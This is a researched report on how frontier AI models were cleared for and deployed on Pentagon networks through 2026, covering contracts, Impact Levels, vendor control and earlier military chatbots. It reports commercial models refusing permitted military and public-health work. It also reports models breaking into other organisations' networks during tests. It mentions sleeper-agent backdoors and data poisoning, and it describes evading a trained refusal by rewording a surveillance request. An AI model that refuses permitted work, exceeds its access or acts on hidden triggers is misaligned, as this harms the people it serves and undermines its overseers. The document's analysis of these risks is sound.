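# Frontier AI models on the Pentagon's unclassified and classified networks as of February 2026

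## Classification levels and how a commercial model is cleared for them

On 11 February 2026, Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the US Department of Defense was pressing OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to put their AI models on its classified networks without many of the restrictions that ordinary users face. Reuters also reported that Anthropic was then the only AI company with a model available in classified settings, and that users there accessed the model, Claude, through other firms' products. Less than three months later, the department had announced agreements with eight companies for the same networks, so statements about which models run where in May 2026 may not hold for February.

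The Department of Defense, known as the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Their makers built them to run in large commercial data centres and to answer anyone with an account. A Pentagon network, by contrast, holds information only up to a certain sensitivity, and an official has to approve each system that runs on it.

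### Levels of information and the networks that carry them

The government holds a good deal of unclassified information that still needs protection, officially called controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is information that the government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. Personnel files and contract data are common examples. The definition comes from the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the cloud rulebook of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks.

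President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 sets three classification levels. Officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Some intelligence is also designated sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which only people approved for its particular compartment may see.

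Three networks carry most of this material. NIPRNet, the Non-secure Internet Protocol Router Network, carries unclassified information, including CUI, and connects to the public internet through gateways the department controls. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries Secret information as well as Confidential information, which has no comparable network of its own. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret information. SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning physically or logically cut off from the public internet.

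A contracting officer drafts a solicitation on NIPRNet. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for unclassified work like this, and suggested using it to write documents and conduct research, as Arroyo reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025). A staff planning an air mission would typically work on SIPRNet. An analyst comparing intercepted communications with satellite images of the same site would usually need JWICS. Reuters gave mission planning and weapons targeting as examples of classified work without tying either to one network, and both can draw on Secret and Top Secret material.

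### Impact Levels, and the label "IL7"

DISA grades cloud services on a separate scale of Impact Levels (ILs). The level depends on the sensitivity of the data a service may hold and the harm that would follow if the data leaked or someone tampered with it.

| Level | Data the service may hold | Who may share the cloud | How users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data, and unclassified data of low sensitivity that is not CUI | Any customer, including the public | The internet |
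| IL4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data | US governments at all levels and companies that support them | NIPRNet, for most of the department |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | The department, other federal agencies and their contractors | NIPRNet, for most of the department |
| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | The department, other federal agencies and their contractors, on dedicated infrastructure | Private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits |

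The numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA merged those levels into the others in an earlier revision, as FedScoop reported in *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

CUI can belong at either IL4 or IL5, and choosing between them takes some judgment. Data from a national security system belongs at IL5 or higher even when it is unclassified. This legal category includes systems for intelligence activities and for the command and control of forces. For other CUI, an authorizing official, who has the formal power to accept a system's risks, decides whether IL4 gives enough protection.

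Only a company under contract to the department or another federal agency may offer an IL6 service. The provider must run it entirely on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its other machines. DISA still expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product. A classified Gemini service can therefore closely resemble the one Google sells to businesses without sharing any servers with it.

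DISA's scale ends at IL6. The guide does not cover work above Secret, except to note that the intelligence community has approved cloud services for it. Yet the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the press release of 1 May 2026 about the eight companies, uses the term "Impact Level 7" without defining it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains it as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The natural reading is Top Secret, but the label does not identify a particular network or the rules under which a system was approved.

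For Top Secret work, companies usually cite Intelligence Community Directive 503. The current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It applies to systems that handle sensitive compartmented information (SCI) and to systems of any classification that the intelligence agencies operate mainly with national intelligence funding. An authorizing official, who must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer, accepts a defined level of risk for one system, at one security level, in one environment. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse. Approval on a Secret network does not carry over to a Top Secret one, because the official has to evaluate the system on each. Agencies should accept one another's security tests as far as practical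 but still test whatever differs in the new setting.

Vendors often say "accreditation" where the directive uses "authorization". ODNI retired "accreditation" in a 2015 amendment, *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management*, and the two words now refer to the same kind of decision.

### How a model crosses the air gap

Users normally send prompts over the internet to a data centre, where specialised processors run the model and return an answer. SIPRNet users cannot send prompts outside the network, so the model has to run inside it. Anyone with the model's weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training, and the software to run them can operate the model without further help from its maker. The maker gives the weights to the department or a prime contractor, and technicians transfer them onto the network, typically on storage media they have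 scanned or through a device that passes data in only one direction.

Before a frontier model can run in the closed environment, which engineers call an enclave, the enclave needs servers with graphics processors (GPUs). It also needs every supporting function of a cloud, because nothing inside can call on an outside service. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists GPU servers, the Gemini Pro and Flash models, identity management, encryption keys, audit logs, intrusion detection, backups and a pricing calculator among the components of the IL6 version. The number of GPUs inside also limits how many people can use the model at once, since the vendor cannot add capacity from its public data centres.

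Authorization at the Impact Levels takes two steps. First, some part of the department has to sponsor the cloud service, an independent assessor checks its security controls, and DISA grants a provisional authorization if it finds the risk acceptable. This authorization covers only that service, not the whole company. An application that runs on another company's authorized cloud inherits much of the security work but still needs its own authorization. Second, an authorizing official at the military organization that wants the service, which DISA calls the mission owner, considers the risk to the organization's own data and issues an authority to operate. An Army official's approval covers only the Army unless DISA's official also signs, which allows the rest of the department to rely on it.

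Apart from these security requirements, the department also checks whether the model gives sound answers, and the best public description of how it does so comes from litigation. In February and March 2026 the government barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, ruled in its favour on most of its claims. According to the facts the court relied on, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before they approve it for operations. The testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations, though it responds to the department's feedback.

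A cleared model only takes in data and returns output, so someone has to connect it to an application that supplies documents, enforces each user's permissions and displays the answers. Palantir, a data-software company whose products many US commands use, described one such arrangement when it announced that it had brought Claude to classified environments. Claude was available inside Palantir's AIP platform through Amazon SageMaker, a service for running models. Palantir hosted the system in its own IL6 environment with support from Amazon's cloud division.

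The engineers who maintain such a system need security clearances, and a vendor without cleared engineers has to rely on its partner's staff when something breaks. The company also needs its own clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

Updates on an air-gapped network are slower than updates to a public chatbot, which a company can change overnight. Claude is not patched like conventional software, so each newer version is a whole new model that replaces the old one. Anthropic trains and delivers it, and the cloud provider and the department repeat their tests. The air-gapped version can fall behind the public one by however long this takes.

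### What the vendor can no longer see or change

Once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. The court based these findings on the company's sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, runs with a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block requests or affect the model's behaviour. A deployed model also does not change on its own as people use it.

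In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The court found no explanation in the record of how the company could do so, and by August the government had retreated from the claim.

In a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, the government's side raised a narrower worry that is harder to dismiss. It argued that the software could contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic denies that it wants to second-guess military decisions. But a company does shape a model's behaviour before delivery, and no test can cover every prompt users will type. This is true of any supplier's model, and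 the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Classification does not by itself shut the vendor out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different design, in which its models run only in the cloud and not on equipment in the field, its own "safety stack" stays in operation, and OpenAI employees with clearances remain "in the loop". If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes it, the company keeps some of the influence that Anthropic gave up when it handed over a finished model. However, OpenAI's page defends the deal, and it does not say how much those employees would see of any given use.

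### Authorized, available, under contract, in use

Reports that a model is "on" a Pentagon network can describe any of four situations, and much of the confusion about early 2026 comes from treating them as the same.

A model is *authorized* when an official has formally decided that it may run at a given level, which can happen before anyone installs it. It is *available* when it is running on the network and some group of people can open it. It is *under contract* when the department, or a contractor working for it, has agreed terms with the supplier. It is *in use* when people are giving it real work. Establishing use takes different evidence, such as a count of users or an account of a particular task.

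These stages can come in a different order. A company can sign a contract long before its model is authorized for the network in question, and a cloud provider can win an authorization and then wait for its first customer. News reports often conflate the stages. Washington Technology, in *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations*, wrote that Microsoft's AI tools were "now available" at the highest Impact Level, but it was reporting a DISA authorization. The announcement of 1 May 2026, which covered eight companies, is harder to classify. Breaking Defense's headline said the Pentagon was "clearing" the companies, which suggests authorization, and its article described their models as approved for the two classified levels. The department's own release described agreements under which the companies "will provide resources" for deployment. A Pentagon spokesperson then told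 Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract while others were still settling the details. The announcements gave no date on which anyone could use the models, and on this evidence the announcement by itself did not make any of them available.

A tool can also be available to many more people than use it. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the department had rolled out GenAI.mil to more than 3 million employees. By the department's own count, a little over 1.3 million people had used it by May. That count does not distinguish daily users from people who logged in once.

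### Three kinds of limit on use

Three different things can restrict what people may do with a model even after it is on their network. In the public debate of early 2026, people often conflated these restrictions.

The company's *usage policy* lists what customers may and may not do. The parties can adopt, amend or set aside that policy in the *contract's terms*. The Pentagon wants an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use a model for anything the law permits. A *trained refusal* is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. It is part of the weights, so it crosses the air gap with them. Separate filtering software can also block requests where a vendor or customer has installed it, but the monitor on Claude Gov cannot block them.

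In Anthropic's case, the usage policy and the model's refusals were separate issues. The policy that covered the Pentagon's use of Claude in January 2026 was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called it a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Refusals caused trouble at a different agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Its staff were using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, and the model declined some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its mission.

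To see how the limits interact, suppose an analyst on SIPRNet has commercially purchased location records for mobile phones in an American city. The analyst asks the model to list every phone that appeared at any of three protest sites and to work out where each owner lives.

The request violates any usage policy that forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but such a policy stops the work only if the analyst, a supervisor or someone at the contractor knows the rule and follows it. If nobody does, the model may well produce the list, and the company will not find out because it cannot see the prompt.

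If the contract has an "any lawful use" clause in place of the policy, the department's lawyers decide whether the law allows the search. If they conclude that the government may buy such records and analyse them in this way, the request goes ahead. This worried Anthropic in the negotiations, where it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If the contract instead prohibited the search outright, the company would have grounds to complain of a breach, but only afterwards and only if it learned of one.

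A trained refusal takes effect when the analyst makes a request, whatever the lawyers have concluded. The model may detect the purpose of the request and refuse, or it may comply, for instance if the file contains only device numbers and coordinates and the prompt never mentions a protest. An analyst who meets a refusal can also reword the request and try again. The model may also refuse work that both the law and the contract allow, such as searching the same kind of records for a kidnapped soldier's phone. New contract language would not fix that. The company would have to supply a differently trained model, and the department would have to test it and replace the old one with it.

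## The July 2025 prototype agreements with four AI companies

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data and AI across the military, signed research agreements with four AI companies. It awarded the first to OpenAI on 16 June and announced the other three, with Anthropic, Google and xAI, on 14 July. Each has a ceiling of $200 million. The contract terms that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over in early 2026 came up while they were amending Anthropic's agreement.

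The Department of War's official notices, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), contain a few sentences per company and barely differ. The companies were to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's administration. The July notice lists Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company, AIQ Phase LLC, but not xAI. AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed, since CDAO (2025) named xAI as the remaining winner in a press release the same day.

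CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model takes actions as well as producing text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* illustrated the difference with holiday planning, where a chatbot can suggest an itinerary while an agent can book the hotels with your credit card. The press release did not specify what agents would do for the military beyond work in "a variety of mission areas".

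The parties described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) described a pilot programme for cyber defence and administrative work, such as improving health care for service members and analysing purchasing data. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects* reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, company policy prohibited use "for the development or use of weapons". In the same article, a CDAO official said the department needed agents "to increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". CDAO's own earlier list of warfighting uses for AI included weapons development and testing, which OpenAI's policy ruled out. The public wording of the award was broad enough to fit both descriptions, and it did not specify whose rules would prevail if they conflicted.

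### The legal form, the money and the dates

All four are prototype other transaction agreements, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as flexible but binding instruments for funding research and prototypes without all the regulations of a traditional contract. They are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most government purchases and supplies standard clauses on matters such as who owns the resulting data. The Naval Postgraduate School's defence acquisition newsletter, *Issue 249* (2025), pointed out that a company therefore has to negotiate its intellectual property and data rights carefully.

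Limits on how the military may use a model can be negotiated in the same way. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, calls the result "regulation by contract". In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), she suggested that procurement deals increasingly set the rules for military AI, more than laws or regulations do, and may be poorly suited to questions like surveillance and autonomous weapons.

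A prototype agreement can also lead to a much larger purchase. If the department used a competition to award the original agreement and the prototype succeeds, federal law lets it award a production agreement without a new competition. OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement" and that the applications were "yet to be determined".

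The official notices list four separate agreements for fixed amounts, but some of the trade press described the awards differently. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* called them indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency orders varying amounts over a fixed period. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reported that the four companies would compete for task orders. The official notices are the better authority. The July notice applies the indefinite-delivery label to several unrelated contracts, so the label's absence from the AI awards is unlikely to be an oversight.

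The department could spend up to $200 million under each agreement. At the start it legally committed, or "obligated", $1,999,998 per company, about 1% of that ceiling. The four obligations totaled just under $8 million, while much of the coverage mentioned $800 million. Breaking Defense noted that the larger total depended on CDAO exercising every option on all four agreements, "which isn't guaranteed".

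HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page of federal procurement data on OpenAI's agreement, shows total obligations of $1,999,999 as of 31 March 2026, one dollar more than at the start, with no reason given for the increase. OpenAI may have earned more from the department through other contracts, and public procurement data can lag. But nothing in the record suggests that the department had committed anything close to $200 million under this agreement, even after the amendments of February 2026. The equivalent pages for the other companies date from August 2025, so they do not show later spending.

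Sources differ on how long the agreements last. The official notices estimated that the work would finish in July 2026, about a year after each award, but Anthropic announced a "two-year" agreement. Procurement data support the longer period for three of the companies. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* (Anthropic), *HQ08832590013* (Google) and *HQ08832590015* (AIQ Phase) all give an end date of 14 July 2027. OpenAI's agreement originally ran for about a year, to 15 June 2026, and the department later extended it by a year. For the other three, the department may have expected the first funded work to finish within the first year of a two-year agreement, but this is a guess. All four agreements were still running in February 2026, whichever length is correct.

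| Company | Signatory in the notice | Date of notice | Ceiling | Committed at award | End date in procurement data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 June 2027 (originally 15 June 2026) |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |
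| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 14 July 2027 |

### What the released contracts contain

For more than a year, the public knew little beyond these notices and the companies' announcements. In September 2026, the news outlet The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had obtained the documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that has posted them online. The government heavily redacted many of the pages.

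According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". Under all four contracts, the companies are also expected to refine their models repeatedly for areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

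Much of the paperwork concerns advice and information. Under all four agreements, the department may give the companies datasets for measuring how well a model does military tasks, brief them on operations and threats, and share its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies provide access to their best language models, comment on the department's AI strategy, and brief officials on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop.

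Suppose the department wants a model that can sort reports of damaged equipment by urgency. In an ordinary software purchase, it might give the supplier a list of requirements. Under the information-sharing provision, it could also provide a test set of past reports with the correct answers and explain which shortages would delay an operation. The company could use both to adjust its model, then advise the department on whether to wait for the next version, which would give the company influence over what the department buys.

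Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were also to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined situation. The companies agreed to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning they would predict what dangers their upcoming models might pose. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies have a clear view of the next wave of technology and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

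Google's paperwork differs in some details. The company was to brief the Pentagon on the AI "tactics and techniques of adversaries", work more commonly done by an intelligence agency, and to lead several seminars on responsible AI. Extensive redactions make it unclear whether the other three companies had such duties.

The companies' announcements show somewhat clearer differences in what each hoped to supply. Anthropic planned to build working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning existing models trained further on the department's own material. Google offered its specialised AI chips, its data centres across the continental United States, and Agentspace, its product for running AI agents (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). xAI (2025) advertised custom models and engineers with security clearances who would work alongside customers. These were sales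 announcements, and the contracts did not necessarily oblige the department to take anything the companies offered.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the contracts cast "some doubt" on the limits the companies claim to place on military use. She argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have maintained red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". The quoted language does not quite support this, because it lists autonomous systems as an area in which the companies might refine their models, and the term can cover an unarmed supply drone as well as a weapon that selects its own targets. The documents better support her broader point that the companies were much more involved in military AI development than anyone outside had understood.

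Later versions of the contracts add deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### From prototypes to classified networks

The agreements placed the four companies under contract but did not by themselves put a model on a classified network. In July 2025, the companies were at different stages of getting their models authorized and installed.

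Anthropic described Claude's existing classified deployment through Palantir separately from the new award. Google had obtained IL6 and Top Secret authorizations for its air-gapped cloud independently of the CDAO agreement. xAI wrote that its models would be "soon available" in classified environments. OpenAI did not mention classified networks in its announcement.

Military staff also used commercial models through other routes, several of which CDAO listed in its July press release. Combatant commands and headquarters staff had access through an Army workspace built on a product called Ask Sage. Other users had access to models embedded in the department's data platforms, including Advana, which handles business data, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining military intelligence and supporting targeting.

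The clearest evidence on classified use comes from Under Secretary Emil Michael, who in September 2026 called it a mistake that the Pentagon "was solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then the department had held agreements with four suppliers for more than a year. Its dependence on Claude implies that those agreements were not enough to put four models on the classified networks.

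The agreements let officials add work to existing contracts with companies they had already selected, which was presumably quicker than starting again. OpenAI's agreement is the best documented. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded version, numbered P00003, on 6 February 2026. The released copy refers to models with "minimal refusal rates", but both parties say this wording was not in the final contract. A further amendment on 27 February permitted the use of OpenAI's services across classified networks.

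Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal of this kind without prohibitions on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The department later reached agreements with Google and xAI at different times; Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported Google's only in late April. When The Intercept published, the government had released the classified-network documents only for OpenAI. The department therefore clearly used OpenAI's prototype agreement to arrange classified work, and it probably used the same method with the others.

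Michael estimated that by September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models. He told reporters that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He gave no measurements, and he has an interest in describing the change as a success. But having several suppliers under contract seems to have made the switch easier.

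### Testing, and companies that forecast their own risks

One reason the department gave for working so closely with the companies was their expertise. A CDAO official told DefenseScoop that access to "top tier talent from partners like OpenAI is critical" for building agents. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in June that important posts at CDAO itself had been empty since the change of administration, amid rumours that the office might be cut or merged.

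The department also could not match the companies' spending on general-purpose AI. OpenAI had raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025 alone, fifty times the combined ceiling of the four agreements. CDAO therefore argued for a "commercial-first approach," in which the department would buy what industry had already built and help the companies understand military needs well enough to adapt their products.

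Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thought the department was moving too fast. Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than CDAO had taken to arrange the four awards. She argued that, based on published evaluations, the models would probably fall short of the standards the military expects of critical systems.

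She also noted that the department had recently halved the size of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new military systems work under realistic conditions and does not answer to the officials buying them. In Khlaaf's view, the cut "speaks for itself" as a signal that speed had taken priority over safety procedures dating from the 1980s. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* raises the concern that the Biden administration's rules on AI risk were inadequate and might become even weaker under President Trump.

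Khlaaf's technical objections vary in how well they apply to classified networks. One concerned Grok, which had recently praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X. She attributed this to a change xAI had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types. She worried that a company able to steer its model this way would have too much control over military systems. But on an air-gapped network, the company cannot change those instructions remotely, at least in an arrangement like the one for Claude.

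Her other examples apply even to air-gapped networks. An attacker might plant misleading material in the public web pages from which a model learns, or create a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until some trigger appears. The model's weights would carry either flaw onto the network. Khlaaf also warned that if the department fine-tunes a model on military data, someone with access to the model's answers may be able to reconstruct parts of that data. Anthropic had announced this sort of fine-tuning. The risk matters most when some of the model's users are not cleared to see the data.

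DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether it had vetted the models before the awards. A defence official replied that the department would assess their "opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle", but declined to give more detail.

This is a reasonable answer for an experiment, since a prototype is partly meant to reveal what goes wrong. Khlaaf replied that experiments carry risks too, especially with real military data. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more sympathetic to experimenting but disappointed by the official's response. He thought CDAO should have promised to work with the companies on testing. He wanted to see test results from both the companies and the government before anyone used a model operationally.

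Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their model weights, which would let it examine the models much more deeply than it could by asking them questions and reading the answers. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop, "we do not share our model weights." Since a classified network needs its own copy of the weights, the official may have meant that Anthropic lets its cloud partners host that copy but does not allow the department to inspect it.

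According to the 2026 court record, the department and cloud providers tested each new Claude model themselves before it reached military users, which partly answers the complaint about testing. But part of the department wanted the model in service, and the operational test office exists because buyers can be too easily satisfied with what they buy. The record does not describe comparable testing of the other three companies' models. The case for more testing became stronger in February 2026, when the department began turning an agreement for prototypes into one for classified operations.

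After the contracts came out, Khlaaf separately objected to the risk-forecasting exercises because she thinks a company that assesses the dangers of its own products has a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that AI companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to "emphasize self-beneficial skewed risks", such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. A forecast of an arms race gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI. She would prefer independent assessment, and called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for companies to decide which life-or-death risks count.

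She also questioned whether the companies were competent to do it, citing 2026 disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other organisations' computer networks during tests. This supports her doubts about the companies' controls, but it is weaker evidence that they hide risks, since both companies disclosed the incidents themselves.

The department can fairly argue that nobody outside a company knows as much about its unreleased models. An official planning next year's cyber defences would want to hear what those models can do, even from an interested party. It is unclear whether anyone checks the companies' forecasts, and the published portions of the contracts do not describe an outside reviewer. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the department planned to convene a working group on emerging AI capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI listed its members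 as leaders from the AI companies, the cloud providers, and the department's policy and operational staff.

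## Chatbots the services ran before GenAI.mil

Many military staff had already been using language models on government networks for a year or more when the Pentagon signed its agreements with the four AI companies. Individual services and commands had built or bought these tools, partly to stop people pasting official documents into the public version of ChatGPT. The most widely used, the Air Force's NIPRGPT, was due to shut down three weeks after Hegseth opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025.

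### NIPRGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force's chief information officer released NIPRGPT in June 2024. It grew out of Dark Saber, a software platform that Collen Roller developed at the laboratory's site in Rome, New York, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence*. The laboratory presented NIPRGPT as an "experimental bridge" while industry's products matured. Five months later, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, called it "at its heart, a research experiment" in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force's experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*. She said she hoped commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. People mostly used it to summarise documents, draft new ones and write code. Bullock said neither the laboratory nor its vendors had enough computing power for it.

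The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT ran on the unclassified network. They reportedly included customised versions of Gemini and Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. More than 80,000 airmen and guardians tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and 700,000 people across the department had used it by the end. The total cost is not public, but Intelligence Community News' *Arize AI earns AFWERX direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract* reported in August 2025 that one supporting contract, with Arize AI, was worth about $1.2 million a year.

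NIPRGPT started at IL4 and had reached IL5 by October 2024, but the Department of the Air Force's rules were stricter than IL5 required. Its *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) barred personally identifiable information, health records, export-controlled data and anything classified. A supervisor could use NIPRGPT to draft a policy memo but, on a strict reading of the rules, could not use it to write up a named subordinate's performance.

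In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that he was uncomfortable with its security, especially for personal information and some sensitive contract data. The Air Force already prohibited users from entering personal information, so he may have worried as much about what users would type as about the software. The Air Force replied in its FAQ that independent assessors had checked the system and that a certified red team had attacked it to look for weaknesses. Under the department's rules, an Air Force official's approval does not bind the Army, so the Army could block a system the Air Force had approved.

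The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT in 2026 but moved the date up to 31 December 2025, when the current contract ended. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that users had three weeks to save their work and no export tool. They would lose their chat histories, and their uploaded files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically.

### Language models on the Secret network before Claude

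Language models had reached SIPRNet by at least three routes before Palantir announced Claude's arrival in classified environments in November 2024.

In May 2023, Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies data and software for AI, announced that it was deploying a language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. It claimed this was the first such deployment on a government classified network, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. The corps would use the model through Donovan, Scale's platform for helping analysts and planners work through large amounts of information. An older Scale AI product page lists SIPRNet among Donovan's environments and names Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as the model supplier. The announcement is good evidence that a deployment was under way in 2023, but it shows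 little about how much the corps used the model.

By November 2024 Donovan also offered Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale had trained further on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. Dan Tadross, a Scale executive and Marine reservist, told DefenseScoop that some combatant commands were already using it on "certain networks", which he declined to name (*Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users*, 2024).

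Scale wanted a military version because ordinary models kept refusing military questions, even on classified networks. Tadross described an officer in an exercise who asks for a plan, reads "You should seek a diplomatic solution", and slams the laptop shut. In a demonstration, he asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a civilian building nearby. Defense Llama listed factors to weigh, such as the target's hardness and its distance from the building, while an unnamed commercial model apologised and declined. Scale, the seller, chose the prompts, and a model that answers such questions may still answer them incorrectly. Still, the demonstration shows that trained refusals were a practical problem more than a year before the contract disputes of 2026.

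The clearest official evidence of a model on SIPRNet is a U.S. Marine Corps message of 21 October 2024, *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024). In it, the Corps told Marines that CamoGPT, a chatbot from the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, was available on NIPRNet at IL5 and on SIPRNet at IL6. The Corps also offered them NIPRGPT, which was available only on NIPRNet. It suggested using CamoGPT to write award citations, summarise reports and draft weekly situation reports.

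CamoGPT came from a team of three service members and five contractors (Comanse 2025, in *Army Intelligence*). They hosted open models from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral instead of training their own. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a small team can install one behind an air gap without negotiating access with its maker. This probably helps explain how CamoGPT reached the Secret network so early. The Army has not specified which of the models ran there.

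The team began work in the fall of 2023 and deployed CamoGPT the following spring. TechTarget reported about 10,000 Army users early on, and Comanse put the number at 75,000 in August 2025. Neither figure separates SIPRNet users from NIPRNet users. After President Trump ordered an end to diversity programmes, the Army also used the chatbot to look for diversity content in training materials, WIRED reported in *The US Army Is Using 'CamoGPT' to Purge DEI From Training Materials*.

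The best account of chatbot use on SIPRNet comes from Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Its chatbot, CENTGPT, was an adaptation of NIPRGPT for the Secret network. In October 2024 the command's chief technology officer, Sky Moore, said more than 500 people used it, with close to 50 online at a time.

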